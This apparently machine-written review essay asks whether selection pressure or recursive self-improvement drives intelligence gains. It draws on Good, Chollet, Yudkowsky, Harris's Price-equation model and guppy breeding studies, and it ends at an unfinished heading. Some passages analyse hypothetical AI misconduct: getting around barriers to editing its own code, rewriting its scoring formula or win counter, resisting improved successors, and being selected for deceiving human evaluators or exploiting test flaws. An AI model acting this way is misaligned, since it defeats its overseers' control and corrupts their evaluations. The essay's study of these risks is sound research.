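# Do selection pressures or recursive self-improvement drive gains in intelligence?

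## The question and the two accounts

Large increases in intelligence have come about in two ways. Some lines of animals evolved larger and more capable brains over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers took a few decades to build machines that now do much of what human minds do. There are two competing accounts of what drives such increases. According to the *selection account*, gains in intelligence come mainly from pressures that reward more intelligent variants, such as predators, rivals or paying customers, and the gains stop where the reward stops. According to the *self-improvement account*, gains come mainly from systems redesigning themselves or their successors, with each gain making further gains easier. Such a system would keep improving even without outside pressure.

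Forecasts of *takeoff speed*, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, depend heavily on which account is closer to the truth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether society faces explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Patel expected this to lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. That forecast requires something close to the self-improvement account. If selection drives most of the gains, takeoff can go no faster than markets, rivals and tests can sort better systems from worse ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*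 (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession.

### Terms

*Intelligence* here means ability across many tasks, including AI research. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the fullest early defence of the self-improvement account, defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the power to steer events toward preferred outcomes, in many domains, without wasting computation. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could do this only in chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. By this definition natural selection is also an optimizer, though slower and less efficient than human engineering, so the driving forces of both accounts can be compared on one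 scale.

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replies in *The Singularity* that the debate doesn't depend on whether it is. In his view, it is enough that systems with more of some capacity, such as programming ability, can build systems with still more of it, and that other capacities people care about increase along with it.

*Fitness* is the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves or, for AI, how much computing power its descendants receive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, extends this to how much free energy an AI uses or how much of space and time its information occupies. Under *blind selection*, the environment determines which variants reproduce, and nobody chooses them. Under *breeder selection*, people set the test and decide which variants to keep. The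 distinction follows *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, which contrasts "breeder" scenarios with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

The difference between artificial and natural selection matters for reading the evidence, because most computer experiments on evolution are breeding experiments. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* states that simulations that evolve robots model artificial selection and leave out natural selection. Breeders of animals and crops selected for traits that had no bearing on human control of breeding, but AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity itself, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

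An *arms race* is a contest in which each party adapts to the others' adaptations. Arms races are the selection account's main explanation for long runs of growth, since every gain by one party raises the standard the others have to meet.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, however much of the work humans still do. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and they think weak loops that still include people are arguably already running. A system that only gets better at its task does not qualify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, where the improvement had to expand the system's capacity to improve. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns that requirement into a criterion. A system must help build a successor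 for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or which gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also distinguishes RSI from optimization on a single task and from improvements that persist in a system without making it a better improver.

An *intelligence explosion* is RSI strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating for some period. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, breaks the hypothesis into a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Someone could accept the acceleration but doubt the discontinuity, though the two are often claimed together. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors,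 run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. Either could happen without the other, but faster hardware shortens the *generation time*, the time from one system to the successor it helped to build.

### Good's argument

The self-improvement account goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected this to lead to "an explosive development in science", which he guessed would come in 1978.

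The better-known version appeared three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can. If humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
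4. The new machine stands in the same position toward its own successor, and so does each machine after that.
5. Intelligence therefore runs far ahead of the human level, in an "intelligence explosion".

Step 3 of the argument only compares a machine with its human makers, but step 4 requires every later machine to outdo its own maker by a comparable margin. That happens only if a better designer finds the next improvement no harder in proportion to its ability. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis* and considers it the most crucial one in the argument. He sees three ways it could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

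The thesis matters because gains that shrink with each generation can level off well short of superintelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers thinks the thesis need only hold for one class of systems, over enough steps to reach superintelligence.

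The words "in proportion" also allow for improvements becoming harder to make, as they usually do. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still accelerate if the amount of work done each year grows faster than the difficulty.

Yudkowsky frames the question in terms of returns on investment, asking how much new cognitive ability a system gains from a given amount of cognitive work spent on improving itself. He borrows a number from reactor physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, self-improvement dies out. If *k* is slightly above one, AI progress resembles economic growth, steady and exponential, with each system contributing only a small part. If *k* is well above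 one, the first system to reach that point pulls far ahead of all the others. Growth equations can describe these cases precisely, but they cannot determine the value of *k*.

### The selection account in steps

The selection account starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go into muscle, offspring or the immune system. Yudkowsky, though he argues for the other side, explains that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy adds roughly the same fitness wherever the body uses it. If it added more in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more descendants, and their traits would spread until the advantage disappeared. Intelligence therefore increases only until the fitness gained from a little more would equal the fitness lost by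 taking energy from other uses.

A better brain design does not change this on its own. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. If the animal already outwits the deer it hunts, and thinking harder catches no more deer, the brain shrinks and the body uses the spare energy elsewhere. The brain grows only if extra thinking adds more to the animal's fitness than other uses of the energy would. Hominid brains did grow, so Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking kept doing this for a long time.

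The same reasoning applies to AI, where the costs are computing power and money. A developer pays for a more capable model only to the extent that customers, competition or benchmarks reward the improvement. This reasoning doesn't explain where the more capable model comes from, because selection can only keep or discard variants that already exist.

### Three questions often run together

The dispute involves three separate questions: what rewards a gain in intelligence, what produces the new variants, and what limits the process. Much of the disagreement comes from answering one of these questions with an argument about another.

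The reward for an animal is descendants, and for a commercial model it is test scores and revenue. For Good's machine, it would have to be something the machine itself wants. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Yudkowsky argues more generally that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to become smarter, because a smarter system will achieve the goal better. If so, outside pressure is unnecessary. But a system that wants to improve still needs a way to tell a better successor from a worse one. Salvaggio raises this objection to current talk of RSI: "something has to generate a signal, and something has to change that signal". In today's coding and mathematics training, much of the signal comes from automatic checks of right and wrong answers.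 Where people choose those checks, the supposedly self-contained loop includes breeder selection.

The self-improvement account better explains where variants come from, because an engineer, unlike mutation, has some foresight. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can access their own code with a speed and precision that humans lack. They also count two other channels as recursive improvement. One is reusable data, such as proofs, tools and papers, which corresponds to human culture. The other is specialization within groups of agents, which saves resources that then go into further growth. They argue that culture and cooperation did far more than genes to increase human abilities in recent history, so "redesign" need not mean rewriting a mind's blueprint. AI would be new in that the source of variants itself improves from one generation to the next.

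Gains in intelligence have limits under either account. The birth canal may have limited the size of human heads. In AI research, Genewein and colleagues expect that even very fast digital researchers will have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. They also expect that chip manufacturing will be hard to speed up arbitrarily, and that evaluation may not keep pace with the systems being tested. Growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when progress from automated AI research would start to level off.

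Both accounts can therefore be partly right about the same process. An AI company might have its current model write a thousand candidate changes to the training code, keep the dozen that raise a benchmark score, and train the next model with them. The model's design work produces the variants, the company's breeder selection rewards some of them, and the supply of chips limits how many the company can try. The remaining disagreement is over whether a stronger reward or a better designer would speed up progress more.

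### What each account predicts

| | Selection account | Self-improvement account |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of gain | Tracks the strength of the pressure | Rises even when outside pressure is steady |
| If the pressure ends | Gains stop | Gains continue |
| Where gains appear | Spread over many competitors | Concentrated where the best AI is |
| What sets the pace | How fast the environment or a test can sort variants | How good the current AI is at improving AI |

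Of these predictions, the rate of gain under steady pressure comes closest to a decisive test, but it is hard to observe in the AI industry because investment and competition have grown while the models improved. Acceleration under those conditions fits both accounts. The location of gains is weaker evidence, because fierce competition can leave a single winner and a self-improving lab can lose its lead if its methods leak. The table's distinction on this point matches one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which contrasts a picture in which the only AI that matters sits in the top lab's server room with one in which many AI agents act in the world. A slow pace does not by itself favour selection, since a self-improvement loop that has to wait for experiments would also move at the speed of testing.

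Evidence on these points comes from several kinds of sources. Theory can establish what selection and self-design can do in principle. The evolution of animals and humans is the only long record of selection producing intelligence without a designer. In experiments with digital organisms and game-playing agents, researchers can vary the selection pressure and hold everything else constant. In experiments with self-modifying AI, they use a fixed test and look for gains that compound. Outside the laboratory, malware has faced determined adversaries for decades, and AI companies compete with one another. Those companies have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, which is the most direct evidence on whether a better designer raises the rate of improvement. Researchers can put these measurements into growth models to estimate takeoff speed.

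## What theory says selection and self-design can each do

### Does improvement need outside pressure?

Good's machine would have to keep improving without outside rewards, and Yudkowsky expects this because more intelligence helps with almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) makes the same argument in more detail. He starts from any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Once such a system is capable enough, it can change its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with everything the system does afterwards, so even a chess robot would have a reason to improve itself. If its makers denied it access to its own code, it would have a reason to get around the barrier, for instance by building a second program to run the improved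 computations.

Omohundro also compares self-improvement with selection, and if he is right, selection is the less thorough of the two at removing weaknesses. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A rival could charge it a little for each move and lead it round the circle until its money ran out. Competition in markets and in nature tends to remove such weaknesses, because agents that have them lose resources to agents that exploit them. But competition only removes weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that inspects its own design can also repair faults that no rival has found, as long as the repair doesn't take too many resources.

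Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, concludes the opposite, that a sufficiently intelligent system stops doing anything without evolutionary pressure. He argues that evolved and designed systems get their goals differently. In evolution, the goal of persistence is implicit. Hunger, pain and boredom guide animals toward it, and variants whose drives lead away from it die out. A designed system has an explicit *utility function*, a formula its makers chose for scoring outcomes. The formula, or at least the means of reading it, must be part of the program, so a system that can rewrite its program can also rewrite its goal.

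Menezes illustrates this with a sliding puzzle of eight numbered tiles in a nine-cell grid. The system scores 100 − *n* if it has put the tiles in order after *n* steps, and −*n* otherwise. In his example, two steps are enough, for a score of 98. He then lets the system replace the scoring formula with one that always returns infinity. No arrangement of tiles can score higher, so the system replaces the formula and leaves the puzzle unsolved. Menezes thinks protecting the formula only postpones this outcome, since a superintelligence could by definition defeat any protection humans devise. He adds that better protection makes a designed system more dangerous, because the system then has more time to start its own evolutionary process, whose products would put their own persistence above everything else.

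If this is correct, self-improvement ends when a system becomes intelligent enough to rewrite its own scoring formula, and only selection can take intelligence further. But the argument depends on which formula is used to score the rewrite, and the system still has the old one when it makes its choice. By the old formula, a rewrite that takes one step and leaves the tiles scrambled is worth −1, while solving the puzzle is worth 98. Menezes scores the rewrite by the new formula, which a system would do only if its real goal were a high number in its own memory.

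*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes this reply with a proof that an agent able to modify itself will not choose to change its utility function or how much it discounts the future. The result agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine", which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. The later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares agents that can rewrite their policy (their rule for choosing actions) with agents that can rewrite their utility function. The consequences are mostly similar, but some pitfalls arise only for agents that can rewrite their utility function.

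Menezes is still right about some systems. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize the register, it can increase the number without playing chess, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. Designers may not know which robot they have built, because the register and the wins rise together until the robot learns to edit the register. Omohundro also lists three unusual cases in which a system should, by the standard of its current goal, change that goal, though only the first resembles Menezes's case. The goal might refer to its own stored formula, the formula might take up so much memory that the system gains by deleting unused parts, or a new desire to retaliate might deter an enemy.

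A more recent objection is that the present-goal reply establishes less than it seems to. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal isn't irrational for doing so, because it did what the goal required while it had it and no longer has it afterwards. This argument is about what rationality requires and doesn't predict that agents will drop their goals. An agent that ranks its actions by their distant consequences will still rank dropping the goal low. An agent that considers only the result of its next action has no such reason to keep its goal, so the reply to Menezes works best for systems that plan far ahead.

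The reply also creates a difficulty for Omohundro, because an agent that judges everything by its present goal has to consider whether an improved successor would share it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as humans do. Suppose an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it copies this rule into a stronger successor, the successor gets credit only for its own paper clips, and the two compete for resources. Salib thinks an AI would face much the same problems if it edited its own code instead.

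Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the danger of doing so, and giving the improved system the right goals. Human-level intelligence seems to be enough to recognize the danger, but humans have not worked out how to give AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". People at AI companies decide whether to train a successor, so a model's reluctance would matter only if the model could act on it. Salib also accepts that an arms race could produce self-improvement even if every AI opposed it, though he thinks AIs could cooperate to prevent this more easily than humans can. If they failed, the systems that took the risk could outcompete the cautious ones, and selection would then favour a tendency to self-improve.

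Humans are a partial test of Omohundro's claim, since they are intelligent and pursue goals. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that people don't often try to become more rational, and that some deliberately avoid it, such as the Puritan John Cotton, who distrusted learning. Omohundro, however, cites the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion. The case study concludes that his thesis needs further assumptions. The most important is probably that the system weighs long-term consequences consistently, which most people don't do. Menezes has not shown that selection is necessary for a system that meets this condition and has a goal concerning the outside world.

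### How much intelligence can gain from working on itself

A system with a reason to improve itself may still be unable to find improvements. The blogger Alexander Kruel raised this problem in his 2011 post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, where he compares intelligence to a searchlight for unknown discoveries. More intelligence makes the light brighter, but the remaining discoveries may also lie further apart. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than these distances, and Kruel sees no reason to assume that it does. This is a doubt about Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

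Kruel also argues that if finding each gain in intelligence takes far more computing power than the last, a rational agent should at some point stop trying to become more intelligent and instead pursue its goal directly or get better sensors. Omohundro's argument allows this, because it favours only changes whose benefits justify the resources they use. Even without rivals, a self-improving AI could therefore face diminishing returns and stop when its resources do more good elsewhere, just as Yudkowsky's hunting animal stops growing its brain.

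Kruel thinks intelligence has an advantage over evolution because it can aim at a goal, plan ahead, experiment, copy other people's solutions, and reach designs whose intermediate stages would be useless. But Kruel also thinks both depend on luck for real novelty, and suspects that large gains in intelligence need such novelty. One reader replied that innovation is more common where there are more scientists with more time to think. But more scientists would also have more lucky accidents, so this doesn't settle whether novelty depends on luck. Another reader noted that universities now have many more scientists than in the nineteenth century but don't constantly produce ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. How quickly returns to research effort fall is a question for the growth models.

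A reader in the same discussion suggested a more technical reason for doubt. Designing circuits and managing computer memory involve problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. If no such method exists, better hardware and software might soon become very hard to design. The reader added that this argument isn't decisive, because the underlying theory describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows as problems get larger, and the cases engineers meet may be much easier.

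Kruel also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from only the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. By then, the deep learning researcher François Chollet had published a broader argument against the self-improvement account, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

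Chollet's central claim is that there is no general intelligence to increase. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern, and the real world has many. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule that goes back to Laplace gives

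chance of heads on the next flip = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a one in six chance. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does better if the coin has exactly that bias, but its advantage is slight after a couple of hundred flips, and it fails with other coins. A human can also recognize a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule treats as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The human copes with more kinds of environment than Laplace's rule, which copes with more than the fixed rule, so generality comes in degrees even though no predictor is good at everything.

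Chollet argues next that intelligence can grow only together with a body and an environment. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. MIRI replies that any learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot. People learned Go over many centuries from one another's games, and the program AlphaGo Zero passed them after three days of playing against itself, so its need for practice was only a weak limit on its growth. But Go has fixed rules and an exact test of success, and a program can play millions of games quickly, while learning to run a better AI experiment requires running experiments. AlphaGo Zero also became better at Go without becoming better at designing Go programs, so it is evidence about fast learning and not about recursive self-improvement.

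The two also disagree about what can be inferred from human geniuses. Chollet observes that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so differences among them reveal little about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, the same reasoning would have ruled out humans walking on the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply defeats the inference from geniuses but leaves open how much a larger or faster artificial mind would gain.

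Chollet argues that civilization, not the individual brain, improves itself. In his view, books, tools and institutions hold most of human problem-solving ability, and brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things like technology. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain matters so little. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers are no faster, and guesses that progress might speed up fifty times. He also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against thousands of players coordinating online as a sign that many minds working together can be inefficient.

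Chollet expects bottlenecks and counter-reactions to limit self-improving systems to linear progress or to growth that levels off. Yudkowsky offers the world economy as a counterexample, because it has grown exponentially as a result of people finding ways around shortages. He largely agrees that recent scientific progress has looked linear, but he blames human institutions and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. His explanation is speculative, and if ideas become harder to find, a unified agent would face that difficulty too.

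In his reply, Yudkowsky shows that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, and says he isn't trying to prove more than that. He doesn't show that returns are large enough for one. Kruel's and Chollet's strongest point is that a mind needs outside feedback to find out which of its ideas work.

### Separating selection from self-design

Evolutionary biologists use George Price's equation to divide a change in a population exactly between selection and everything else. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris starts from this equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). He derives it for organisms, but the same steps apply to a population of AI designs.

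Number the designs *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the population that has design *i*, *f*ᵢ the fitness of that design, and *z*ᵢ its score on some trait, such as a test of research ability. The mean fitness *F* and the mean score *Z* are

*F* = Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ  and  *Z* = Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all designs. Selection changes the shares. A design with twice the mean fitness doubles its share, and in general the share after selection is

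*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / *F*

Each design then produces successors, whose average score is *z*′ᵢ. The new mean *Z*′ is therefore Σ *s*ᵢ*z*′ᵢ. Writing *z*′ᵢ as *z*ᵢ + (*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) and subtracting the old mean gives

*Z*′ − *Z* = Σ (*s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ *s*ᵢ(*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)

The first sum equals the covariance of fitness and score, divided by mean fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The result is the Price equation:

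*Z*′ − *Z* = Cov(*f*, *z*) / *F* + Σ *s*ᵢ(*z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)

The change in the average score is a selection term plus a transmission term. The selection term is positive if designs with higher scores leave more descendants. The transmission term is the average change in score from a design to its successors. In biology, mutation usually makes this term negative for fitness, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. Self-design is the case in which the transmission term is positive, because successors score higher than the designs that made them.

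Suppose three equally common designs score 10, 12 and 14 and have fitness 1, 2 and 3. Selection changes their shares to one sixth, one third and one half, which raises the mean score by 0.67, from 12 to 12.67. If each design also produces a successor that scores one point higher, self-design adds 1, and the new mean is 13.67.

The difference between the terms becomes clearer over several generations. Let each successor keep the fitness of the design that produced it, and let self-design go on adding one point each time:

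| Generation | Added by selection | Added by self-design | Mean score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1 | 15.14 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 16.44 |

Selection adds less each generation because the best line displaces the others. In total it can add only two points, the difference between the original mean of 12 and the best original score of 14. Once all designs are alike, the selection term is zero, and only self-design continues.

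The example assumes that self-design adds one point per generation, so it doesn't show that self-design is the stronger force. If the gains had been 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, self-design would also have added only two points in total. The Price equation holds for any figures, so it can divide up a change without explaining it. Kruel and Yudkowsky disagree about the size of the transmission term in later generations.

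The terms can also reinforce each other, because selection that favours good designers speeds up self-design. Suppose the weakest of the three designs cannot improve its successor at all, the middle one adds one point, and the best adds two. Self-design would add one point on average without selection, but it adds 1.33 with selection because the best designer then makes up half the population. The division between the terms depends on what counts as a generation. If an AI tries a hundred changes and keeps the best one before releasing a successor, the whole gain counts as self-design, even though the AI used selection to get it.

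Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher in 1930, follows if the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exact copies. The transmission term disappears, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

*F*′ − *F* = Var(*f*) / *F*

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. In the example it rises from 2 to 2.33. It stops rising when only the fittest of the original types remain. The theorem only covers reproduction without mutation, though people sometimes take it to mean that evolution always makes populations fitter.

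With a lot of mutation, the fittest design may even lose to a less fit one whose offspring stay closer to their parents' fitness. Harris describes fitness as a landscape in which a tall, narrow peak stands near a lower, broader one. Offspring born on the narrow peak soon mutate off it, while those born on the broad one mostly stay where fitness is still decent. By his formula, if mutations can change two traits and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, a population on the peak grows at only 38% of the rate its height would allow. On a peak ten times as wide, it grows at 90% of that rate, so the broad peak wins even if it is only half as high. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

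### Evolution when AIs design their successors

Descendants matter even more for AI, because one round of redesign can change far more than a mutation does. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. The tree never ends, and no program appears on it twice. Harris considers a return to an earlier program practically impossible, because the number of programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

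In the report's terms, this process combines breeder selection with self-design. A program's code determines which successors it proposes, and humans decide the program's fitness, which is how much computing power those successors get. They might base this on a measured result on some task or on their own judgment, for instance after talking with the AI.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, there is never more than one kind of program at a time, so selection has no effect and fitness can decline to zero. The definition of self-design allows an intelligent program to design worse successors, though it seems odd that one would. A temporary decline could also be a necessary step toward a much better design.

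Long-term success depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of a program, let it and its descendants reproduce for *t* generations, and let *S*(*t*) be the total number of descendants at the end. The lineage exponent is the value that

*S*(*t*)^(1/*t*)

approaches as *t* grows, if it settles on one. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, and program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations B's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and later it takes over almost the whole population. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2. A developer who compared only A and B themselves would have chosen the wrong one.

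A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's total includes the descendant's whole line. Wherever all the exponents exist, evolution works by elimination. Lines whose exponent falls below the original program's may grow for a while, but their share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and these changes in fitness halve in size every generation. Every line with even one decrease in fitness eventually dies out.

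Harris then asks what would guarantee that fitness rises. If every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself, the long-run average growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. This is only a lower bound, and the population's mean fitness may keep rising and falling above it.

Mean fitness is guaranteed to approach the highest reachable value, with nearly all programs ending up close to it, if fitness has an upper limit and a stricter condition holds, which Harris calls *η-locking*. Under this condition, every program has at least probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever makes further copies of itself.

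For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. Once a program with fitness 1.9 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 every generation. Unlocked programs may have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies, so the unlocked group can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies with a fitness below 1.9 also fall behind. The population therefore comes to consist of locked programs with a fitness of at least 1.9, and the same reasoning applies to 1.99 and any other value below 2.

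The locked programs that take over no longer design anything new. Self-design finds the better programs, but the guarantee comes from keeping copies of them and letting selection multiply the best. An AI developer can do something similar by saving each model and going back to it if the next one is worse. The theorem also assumes a ceiling on fitness, which an intelligence explosion might not have. Without one, η-locking still ensures that mean fitness exceeds any given level at some time, but a large share of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness. Harris doesn't know whether the mean could also keep falling back to low levels.

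Fitness rises in all these results, but it may depend on things other than capability. Harris considers a case in which humans give an AI's descendants more computing power partly because the AI is useful and partly because it has deceived them about how useful it is. He assumes that the two contributions add up, that programs pass on capability and deceptiveness independently, and that η-locking and the ceiling on fitness both hold. Evolution then drives both traits to their highest reachable values. For example, if capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 3, total fitness approaches 13, which is possible only if both contributions approach their maximums.

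Selecting programs by automatic tests could remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but Harris notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The assumption that capability and skill at deception are independent is also doubtful, since a more capable AI would probably be better at deception. Selecting for capability alone could then make deception more effective, even though it would not directly reward deceiving people.

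Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. The AIs in it don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to humans' actions, and they cannot change how they design successors based on the state of the population. They also cannot merge code from different lineages or reuse parts of earlier systems, as programmers routinely do. The main theorems describe what happens as the number of generations grows without limit, so they give no estimate of takeoff speed. The model also leaves out arms races, because a program's fitness never depends on which rivals it faces.

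## Evidence from the evolution of animal and human intelligence

Over the past four million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size, from slightly larger than a chimpanzee's to about 1.3 kilograms. Nobody designed these brains, so their growth is the strongest example for the view that selection drives gains in intelligence. Forecasters also use it to estimate how hard it will be to make machines more intelligent. Whether it can support those estimates depends on what made brains grow. Biologists have studied this by breeding animals, comparing species and building mathematical models.

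Most of this work measures brain size because researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct species. Species with larger brains tend to have more neurons, but they don't necessarily think better. Breeding experiments can test whether brain size and cognitive ability are connected.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their experiment breeding guppies, a small freshwater fish, for brain size relative to body size. They started three separate stocks from wild-caught fish and bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each. By the fifth generation, the large-brained fish had brains 15.4% larger relative to body size and 11.9% more neurons than the small-brained fish, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*.

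After only two generations, the team tested whether females could learn to find food by number. They put a card with four symbols on one side of the tank and a card with two on the other, and always fed each fish beside the same number. Then they removed the food and recorded which side the fish swam to first. The two symbols were larger than the four during training, but all symbols were the same size in the test, so the fish could not choose by symbol size. Large-brained females did better, but they also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

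The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish ate every day, since the training food was the only food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) also found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict how 96 females learned a later task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, so a larger brain helps guppies with only some tasks.

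A larger brain can also help guppies stay alive. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put guppies from large-brained and small-brained lines into six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies, and counted the survivors every week for five months. Survival was 13.5% higher among large-brained females than among small-brained ones, but brain size made no detectable difference for males. But Kotrschal (2015) found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks and didn't digest food more efficiently to make up for their smaller guts.

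These results fit the selection account's claim that intelligence stops increasing where its costs outweigh its benefits. Breeders needed only a few generations to produce larger brains from genetic variation that wild guppies already carried, so a lack of variation probably did not keep guppy brains small. Selection in the wild had plenty of time to produce larger brains if they had been worth their cost.

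### Predators and prey

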